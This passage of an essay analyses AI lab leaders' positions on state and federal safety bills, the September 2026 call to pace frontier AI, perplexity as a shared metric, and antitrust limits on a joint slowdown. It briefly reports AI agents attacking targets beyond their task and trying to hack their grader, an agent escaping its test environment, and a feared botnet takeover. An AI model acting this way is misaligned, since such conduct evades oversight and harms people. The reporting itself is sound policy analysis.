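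The two sides first fought over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. By February 19, a fund backed by AI billionaires had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Anthropic's donation was about 0.2% of its annualized revenue at the start of 2026. A company that only wanted a reputation for safety might spend that much, but the money helps candidates who could pass laws that bind Anthropic, so it is better evidence of sincerity than the same amount spent on advertising. Brockman's donations were his own, so they are better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's, and weaker evidence still of Altman's.

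### Audits in Illinois and Massachusetts

In 2023 Altman asked for audits by experts independent of both the company and the government. New York's legislature put outside audits into the RAISE Act, but the requirement disappeared during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois and Massachusetts took up the idea in 2026.

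At the start of the year, OpenAI backed a different bill in Illinois, SB 3444. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that the bill would have protected developers from liability when their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or did over $1 billion in property damage. Developers would have lost that protection if they had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. They would also have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce this. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on AI liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill.

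An OpenAI spokesperson first defended SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Clawdbytes (2026) reports that Chris Lehane of OpenAI later called the blanket support an oversight and said the liability shield had never been the company's position. Such an oversight would be surprising, because the shield was the bill's main benefit to OpenAI.

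Capitol News Illinois reported that OpenAI and Anthropic then supported another Illinois bill, SB 315, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audits. The bill became law in July. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outsider to audit it every year, starting in 2028. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher fine is only 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and less than 0.005% of Anthropic's annualized revenue as of August 2026.

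The Massachusetts Senate went further in July, proposing that independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of the leading labs' models at least once every 120 days and publish their findings. Under the Illinois law, auditors mostly check whether a lab is following its own guidelines, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge the danger for themselves (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The state could not use their findings to halt development, however.

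Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country," but OpenAI opposed it. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks, and it wanted other states to copy Illinois. Google also differed with Anthropic over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

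In September, Axios reported, Bores accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what the companies say in public, and Massachusetts was among the states he had in mind. He was not a neutral observer, given what had happened to the audits in his own bill and the money people in the industry had spent against him. But his charge about Massachusetts is largely accurate, because OpenAI opposed outside reviews there that resembled the ones Altman had requested and gave the government less power than he had wanted.

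OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Such a policy would be useful but voluntary.

Fowler's point about cyber defense is a serious one, because delaying a model that finds security flaws could leave those flaws open for longer. But the state could not block anything, so any delay would come from the reviews themselves or from OpenAI's response to their findings. OpenAI also raised this objection weeks after Altman told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest.

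The Massachusetts House passed its version of the bill without the AI provisions. The bill dies if the two chambers don't agree on a text by January 5, 2027, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026).

### The draft that Anthropic took to Congress

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its main terms. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report any such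 risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result.

To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's opinion or the evaluator's. The court would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

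Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including the ones Anthropic had helped to pass. But the FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and license them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft was better in some ways, such as its rules on company security and automated AI research.

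Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented its June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The draft's court procedure was one of the options in the framework, but the draft followed the framework less closely on evaluators, leaving out the government ratings and random assignment that Anthropic had suggested.

Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal policy team, said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court procedure, arguing that the power to stop a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that the government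 could never use that power. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government should be able to block a model first and let the company challenge the decision quickly in court.

Amodei took responsibility in his December post. He wrote that congressional offices had asked to see the framework as legislation, and that the draft was meant as part of a longer process. He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented it as what looked like a complete bill, and that its wording on state laws was too broad. He said he had not read it himself because it was not a serious push to pass a bill, and contrasted this with the weeks he had spent on SB 1047.

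He also gave a general argument for involving a court. He wrote that an agency that can block models at will may never develop a rigorous process and may approve too much, while one that must justify its decisions tends to be more careful. This is a reasonable argument for making the agency give reasons that a judge can review, but it does not explain why the judge should hear about the harm of blocking a model and not the harm of allowing it.

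The leaked October draft is a rare record of what Anthropic asked for in private. The company was more lenient on evaluators there than in public, which does not fit the idea that only politics kept it from asking for stricter rules. Amodei describes the opposite in California, where he says Anthropic wrote a stronger draft of SB 53 before lawmakers compromised to win over another large company. That is his own account, whereas Anthropic did not choose to publish the October draft.

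### Requests and positions side by side

| Rule and company | Earlier request | Position | Reason given | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk class, 2022: OpenAI | None yet | Against including GPT-3 | GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself | Strict duties for its main products |
| SB 1047, 2024: OpenAI | Licenses, tests and outside audits | Opposed | Rules should be federal, and talent might leave | Safety plans, audits and possible penalties |
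| SB 1047, 2024: Anthropic | Compulsory tests | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Benefits "likely" exceeded costs | Modest, since it already had a safety plan |
| SB 1047, 2024: Musk | A six-month pause | Supported | AI may endanger the public | The same duties for xAI's costliest models |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws, 2025: Anthropic | Compulsory tests | Opposed the freeze | AI was changing too fast | Hostility from parts of the government |
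| Illinois SB 3444, 2026: OpenAI | Licenses, tests and outside audits | Supported, then disowned the liability shield | It would reduce harm and keep AI available | None, as it would have limited liability |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026: OpenAI | Outside audits | Supported | Companies need clear expectations | A yearly audit from 2028 and small fines |
| Massachusetts reviews, 2026: OpenAI | Outside audits | Opposed | Delays to cyber defense and conflicting state rules | About three published reviews a year |
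| Massachusetts reviews, 2026: Anthropic | Outside evaluators | Supported | The proposal was clear and strong | About three published reviews a year |
| Federal draft, 2026: Anthropic | Government power to block models | Wrote the draft | The blocking power needs limits | Regular evaluations, with blocking only through a court |

### How much a company's opposition reveals

People who want regulation often oppose particular bills, because bills can be badly written. Suppose a company that sincerely wants rules would oppose a given bill 40% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time. If we start out 50% confident that a company is sincere, its opposition to one bill should lower our confidence to 33%. If it then supports a bill that is easy to comply with, which 80% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would support, our confidence should rise only to 40%. These numbers are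 invented, but they illustrate why OpenAI's support for SB 315 does not cancel out its opposition to stricter bills.

The defense that a company is waiting for a better bill is most convincing for OpenAI's European paper and Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047. OpenAI was writing about a much weaker model than the ones Altman later wanted to license. Anthropic named the changes it wanted and then gave the amended bill some support, though Amodei is our main source for the political reasons.

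The argument is weaker for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, because Altman did not take the next opportunity to ask for strict federal rules. It mostly fails in Massachusetts. OpenAI could not object to state regulation as such, since it was recommending the Illinois law to other states, and the reviews it opposed were closer to Altman's request than the audits it accepted. The argument is weaker still for SB 3444, because OpenAI was supporting a weak bill rather than holding out for a stronger one.

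Anthropic's federal draft is also hard to defend as the most that Congress would accept, because a stronger bipartisan bill already existed and public concern had grown since its introduction. After officials froze its models in June, the company may have feared an arbitrary government more than a weak one. That fear would be understandable, but acting on it would protect Anthropic. Amodei later promised to support embedded evaluators and a waiting period before labs use new models for AI research. Those measures are more demanding than the draft, and the bills of 2027 will give him a chance to keep his promise.

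The responses to these bills also came from companies rather than their leaders. Hassabis did not run Google's lobbying, so Google's objections in California and Massachusetts are weak evidence of his own views. Altman and Amodei have much more control over what their companies say, even if Amodei did not read every draft.

### Lobbying against strict rules and the charge of capture

OpenAI's record makes it harder to accuse the company of wanting heavy regulation to keep out smaller rivals. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and the Massachusetts reviews only to leading labs. OpenAI could have asked lawmakers to extend both bills to smaller competitors, but it opposed them instead. If Amodei is right that every large AI company hated SB 1047, none of them saw it as a useful way to hold back smaller rivals.

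Critics therefore cannot consistently accuse a company of both promoting a strict bill to crush its competitors and lobbying to defeat that same bill. A company could, however, want a mild federal law that replaces stricter state laws. OpenAI's preference for uniform rules and Anthropic's October draft both fit that aim. Such a law would help large and small developers alike, but the people whom the stricter laws were meant to protect would lose out.

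## The agreement among four leaders in September 2026 and what followed

Most offers to slow down had gone unanswered before September 2026. On September 12, Amodei called for a slower pace, and within hours the leaders of three competing labs publicly agreed with him. After that, leaders could no longer use their rivals' unwillingness as an excuse, and any who had meant their offers could start working out terms.

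This was only a partial test, because the rivals had said they favored a slowdown, not that they had begun one, and Anthropic's June offer depended on other labs verifiably slowing down. But each leader now had much better reason to think the others would at least discuss slowing down.

### The legislators' request

Nine days earlier, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California had called on every frontier lab to establish a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The labs would negotiate the framework together, and third parties would be able to verify it. All five legislators had sponsored laws on frontier AI, and two of them, Bores and Wiener, had fought the industry over their bills.

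The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws. They wanted the labs to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. They did not suggest a pace or a way to tell when safety was far enough ahead, so the labs would have had to negotiate both.

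### Amodei's essay

Amodei's essay came out days after Coxon left Anthropic and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Amodei attributed his change of mind to the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He thought recursive self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

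The agents' behavior worried Amodei more than the damage at Hugging Face, which was small. The agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

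Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He had always asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models at that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

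That is a consistent reason for Amodei to change his mind, but it only covers research. He also wrote that a slower pace would give the public more time to decide how to use the technology, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too, whatever the models could do. By his argument, the value of pacing also depends on what the labs do with the time. A lab that trained its next model six months later but did no extra safety work would gain little of the benefit he described.

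His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, work inside each company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination in democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support, because antitrust law could stand in the way.
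3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, for which it promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Evaluators alone do not slow progress. The limits on progress all come in the second and third steps, and Amodei gave no figure for those limits.

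### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis answered

Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He called the evaluators a great idea, promised that OpenAI would do the same and said he would share more soon.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and followed this with some of his own earlier warnings. He repeated that he considers AGI more dangerous to humanity than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

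Hassabis thought the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

| Leader | On a slower pace | Act he promised for his own company |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Proposed it | To admit embedded evaluators |
| Altman | Agreed | To admit embedded evaluators |
| Musk | Agreed | None |
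| Hassabis | Agreed with the direction, with reservations about the details | None reported |

All four leaders endorsed the aim, and two of them also promised to take action. None promised to slow down by a specific amount or from a specific date. Gibson reported that Altman also told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing development.

Altman's promise was still worth more than Musk's three words, because outsiders could check whether the evaluators had arrived. It would also make later promises easier to believe, because a lab in the assurance game that wants to slow down needs to know that its rival is slowing down too, and an inspector inside the rival could confirm this. Musk could have made the same promise without waiting for anyone, and his comparison with nuclear weapons makes it more striking that he didn't.

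### Trump's response and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea of pacing almost at once, saying it would give China an advantage. On September 14 he called it a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just taken.

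Their silence fits the cheap-talk reading, since people who endorse something because doing so carries no risk tend to drop it once it does. But a sincere executive might also avoid a public fight with a president who can freeze his company's models, as the administration had done to Anthropic in June. Trump's attack made later statements more informative, because anyone who kept asking for a slowdown now risked his anger.

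That same month, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. This matched OpenAI's position in June that governments should set the rules. Such standards could include a limit on the pace of development, but asking for them does not commit OpenAI to anything until governments agree.

On September 29 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei and Musk signed in person, and so did Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Pichai signed for Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

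1. internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended
2. an internal team that checks this monitoring
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent board members that receives the auditors' reports

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. These meetings came closest to the negotiations that the state legislators had wanted, and the president approved of them. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

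Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent. Altman also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

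Amodei's third step made even less progress at first. At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The US and Chinese governments later planned a dialogue in Shenzhen about testing and incidents, but not about the pace of AI development.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Companies that want to limit the pace of AI must first agree on how to measure it. Amodei's call in September had left this open, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) pointed out. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

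A language model learns first by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Developers call this stage pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

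and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tested its models on its internal source code and published the log-perplexities. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of them. The last two columns below are converted from these values, assuming natural logarithms, and the final column gives the geometric mean of the model's probabilities.

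| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Small improvements in the score can therefore come with large changes in what a model can do. OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, and Pachocki thought a similarly rapid series of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

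Perplexity has an advantage as a threshold over the amount of computing used in training, which several laws and proposals use. Better methods let a lab build a stronger model with the same computing, so a fixed limit on computing becomes looser over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around.

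But perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models came almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built GPT-5.2.

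Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company cuts text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 100. If one company cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their models score 1.00 and 0.80. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but neither model is better. The labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also need a shared set of test text that none of them had trained on, and OpenAI's private source code would not be a practical choice for its rivals.

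Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. Publication was therefore a modest sacrifice, though it may also have helped OpenAI by showing investors and recruits that its progress was speeding up. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know each other's progress take more risks, so publishing such figures could make the race more dangerous if no agreement on limits follows.

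Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field could agree on "common limits". Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. He wrote that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of specific capabilities but had not named a concrete metric. The two companies had not agreed on what to measure ten weeks after their leaders agreed on the need for pacing.

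### Altman and Brockman's post

On November 30, hours after Amodei published his second essay on pacing, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* by Altman and Brockman. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

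They proposed two principles. The first was to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The second was that a lab should have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wanted the initial threshold to depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing, and suggested perplexity as a shared measure.

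Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

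Downes goes a little too far, because the principle about monitoring could rule something out. If researchers showed that people could no longer follow what a new model was doing, OpenAI would have trouble explaining why it had continued. But a limit that loosens as confidence grows doesn't restrain a lab unless someone outside the lab decides how confident to be. OpenAI's 2018 Charter had the same weakness.

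Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules, saying that cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. They said OpenAI had already put itself at a real competitive disadvantage in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its test environment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was unimpressed that the head of a leading lab was worried about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

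### Limiting speed and limiting capability

Amodei asked for a limit on speed in his essay that day, while Altman and Brockman asked for a limit on capability. These limits can have very different effects.

Suppose that a lab's newest model has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and that without any limit the lab would lower it by 0.03 a month. The lab would take six months to reach 0.70 under a speed limit of 0.01 a month. Under a capability limit of 0.70, it could get there in two months, but would then have to wait until it could show that its safeguards were good enough.

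If adequate safeguards took two years to develop, the speed limit would let the lab pass 0.70 a year and a half too early. If they took three months, the speed limit would hold the lab back for three months after they were ready. The capability limit would work better in both cases because it makes progress depend on safety rather than on how much time has passed.

A capability limit works less well if nobody knows where the danger starts. Commenting on Pachocki's figures, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. If the danger in this example actually began at 0.72, a lab under the capability limit would reach that level in about 40 days and keep going. Under the speed limit, it would take four months, giving evaluators more time to notice that something was wrong. A careful agreement would probably use both kinds of limit.

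The two proposals also address different fears. Amodei wanted to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman and Brockman worried that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Slowing down alone would not help with this, because slower progress would still eventually produce such a system.

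The proposals are more similar than their names suggest, because Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe, which would tie the pace to evidence. But the choice between them matters commercially. A shared speed limit would keep the leading lab in front, while a requirement to stop at the same level of capability would let rivals catch up once the leader had reached it.

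Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning in September, would therefore lose more from a shared capability limit than from a shared speed limit. So the labs could disagree about which limit to adopt even if all their leaders sincerely want to slow down, like the couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different shows.

### Twelve weeks under the two readings

By December 5, twelve weeks after Amodei's essay, the labs had not announced a common limit or a start date for one. They had agreed to meet about safety standards but had not announced talks about the pace of development.

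If the leaders were sincere and competition had been holding them back, they should have moved to settle the terms once they learned that their rivals agreed. We would expect them to open talks, replace general offers with specific ones, ask the government for permission and make their companies easier to inspect. If they were insincere, we would expect more statements, new conditions and no sacrifices. Some delay is consistent with either explanation, because sincere leaders need time to negotiate and insincere ones can pretend to be negotiating.

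Anthropic and OpenAI did part of what the structural reading predicts. Both promised to let evaluators in, OpenAI published figures useful to its competitors, and Amodei and Altman kept asking for limits after Trump attacked the idea. Amodei also announced two measures that did not depend on a rival's actions: a training delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve future ones.

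The leaders' omissions give more support to the reading that their offers were cheap talk. Altman and Brockman had a measure, published scores and a principle for the first threshold, but they did not write that OpenAI would stop at a particular score if Anthropic and Google did. Amodei did not offer a specific common pace either. Each company could have sent a number to the government, even if lawyers had advised against inviting competitors to match one.

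A leader's failure to make a specific offer is stronger evidence of insincerity than the leaders' failure to reach a joint agreement, because a leader needs nobody's consent to make his own offer specific. Some guessed chances illustrate the difference. Suppose sincere leaders had a 10% chance of agreeing on a common limit within twelve weeks, and insincere ones a 2% chance. Someone who was 50% confident that the leaders were sincere should then drop only to about 48% on seeing no agreement. Now suppose 40% of sincere leaders would have named a number in that time, and only 10% of insincere ones. Confidence in a leader who didn't name one should fall from 50% to 40%.

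Musk best fits the view that the offers were only talk. He agreed in three words and did not promise to do anything. When Trump renamed the technology about two and a half weeks later, Musk announced that he would rename his company to match. Hassabis is harder to judge because he no longer ran Google's lab. Pichai and Kavukcuoglu could have acted on his answer. Google signed the accord, but this did not commit it to slowing down.

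The twelve weeks count most clearly against a simple version of the structural reading, that the leaders would slow down together once each knew the others wanted to. They knew this by the evening of September 12. Either their wish to slow down was weaker than it sounded, or other obstacles also mattered, such as a hostile president, uncertain law and the lack of a shared measure. All three obstacles were real, and the labs could remove only the last one by themselves.

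Amodei had warned that a dangerous swarm might be possible in 6 to 12 months. Twelve weeks is a short time to negotiate an agreement among fierce competitors, but by his estimate it was already between about a quarter and a half of the time the labs had.

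## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

If the four labs had agreed on a common pace after September 12, they might have broken section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law that bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A leader who wants a joint slowdown can therefore blame the law, as well as his rivals, for not slowing down. The strength of that excuse depends on what the law forbids and which lawful steps the labs took.

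### Two ways to judge an agreement

Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges decide what is unreasonable in two main ways.

Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their purpose, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. A plaintiff has to prove that the competitors made the agreement, and the competitors cannot defend it by showing that it did some good.

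Under the rule of reason, the court examines how the agreement affects competition, and defendants usually win. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, such as higher prices or worse products. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, perhaps by allowing a product that none of them could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

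If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to charge $30 a month for a subscription, the per se rule would apply. If they agreed on a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a court would almost certainly use the rule of reason. An agreement to develop new models at half speed is harder to classify. It resembles a limit on output, because customers would get less improvement each year. But courts normally apply the per se rule only to kinds of agreement they know well, and they have no experience with a joint slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe.

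Section 1 covers only agreements. A lab that slows down alone does not break it, and neither does a rival that sees this and decides for itself to do the same.

### The engineers' defense

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred members from competing on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that engineers bidding against each other would cut corners to win work, making buildings and bridges dangerous.

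Without deciding whether the society was right about the danger, the Court held that defendants cannot rely on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", even under the rule of reason. Congress had chosen competition, so anyone who thought competition was harmful in a particular industry had to ask Congress for an exception. The Court added that a general exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

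*Pacing the Frontier* argues, much as the engineers did, that competitive pressure keeps companies from taking enough care. An AI leader who told a court that the labs had to slow down together because racing makes AI dangerous would be making almost exactly the defense that the Court rejected.

The decision still leaves the labs room to defend some agreements, because the Court accepted that an industry's rules can sometimes make competition work better. Most customers cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one, so labs could argue that common safety tests let customers compare products and reward careful companies. That argument supports shared tests and incident reports much better than it supports a promise to train more slowly whatever the tests find.

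One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, warned against letting agencies or courts excuse a loss of competition because it improves safety. He or she thought the Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Engineers* arguably rules this out, and feared that other social goals would soon be used to justify other cartels.

### The carmakers' agreement on pollution

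In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce pollution from cars. The companies had presented their joint work as a public-spirited campaign against smog, and they shared the resulting patents without charging each other. In the government's view, this sharing helped hold the devices back, because a company gained little by inventing a better one if it had to share it. The government also alleged that the carmakers had agreed not to install new devices ahead of one another.

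The companies settled the same year without admitting anything, and the settlement barred them from making such agreements. Because there was no trial, the case does not bind later courts. But it shows the government may treat an agreement about the pace of innovation as a violation even if the companies never discuss prices. European regulators went further in 2021, when they fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A U.S. government waiver would not protect the labs from a similar case in Europe.

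The carmakers were accused of delaying safety equipment, whereas the labs would be delaying a dangerous product. An AI agreement could still hold back safety work too, if it set a common level that no lab had reason to exceed. A better agreement would limit capabilities and leave the labs free to compete on safety.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The only claim in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is that the four companies broke section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

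The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies that day as acceptances. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and cite no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a government waiver, and the plaintiffs call this a sign that he knew the legal risk.

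They also allege private contacts, saying that representatives of the companies had met regularly in a working group since July (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not include Musk's company, SpaceXAI, so the case against it seems to depend largely on Musk's reply to Amodei.

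The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay partly for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price increase, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes each subscription worth 5% less. Each subscriber would lose $1 a month, or $600 million a year across all of them. Antitrust law triples damages, so the award for one year would be $1.8 billion, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

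The plaintiffs admit that no such effect has shown up yet, because models take months to develop. When one does, they will have to prove how fast the models would have improved without the alleged agreement.

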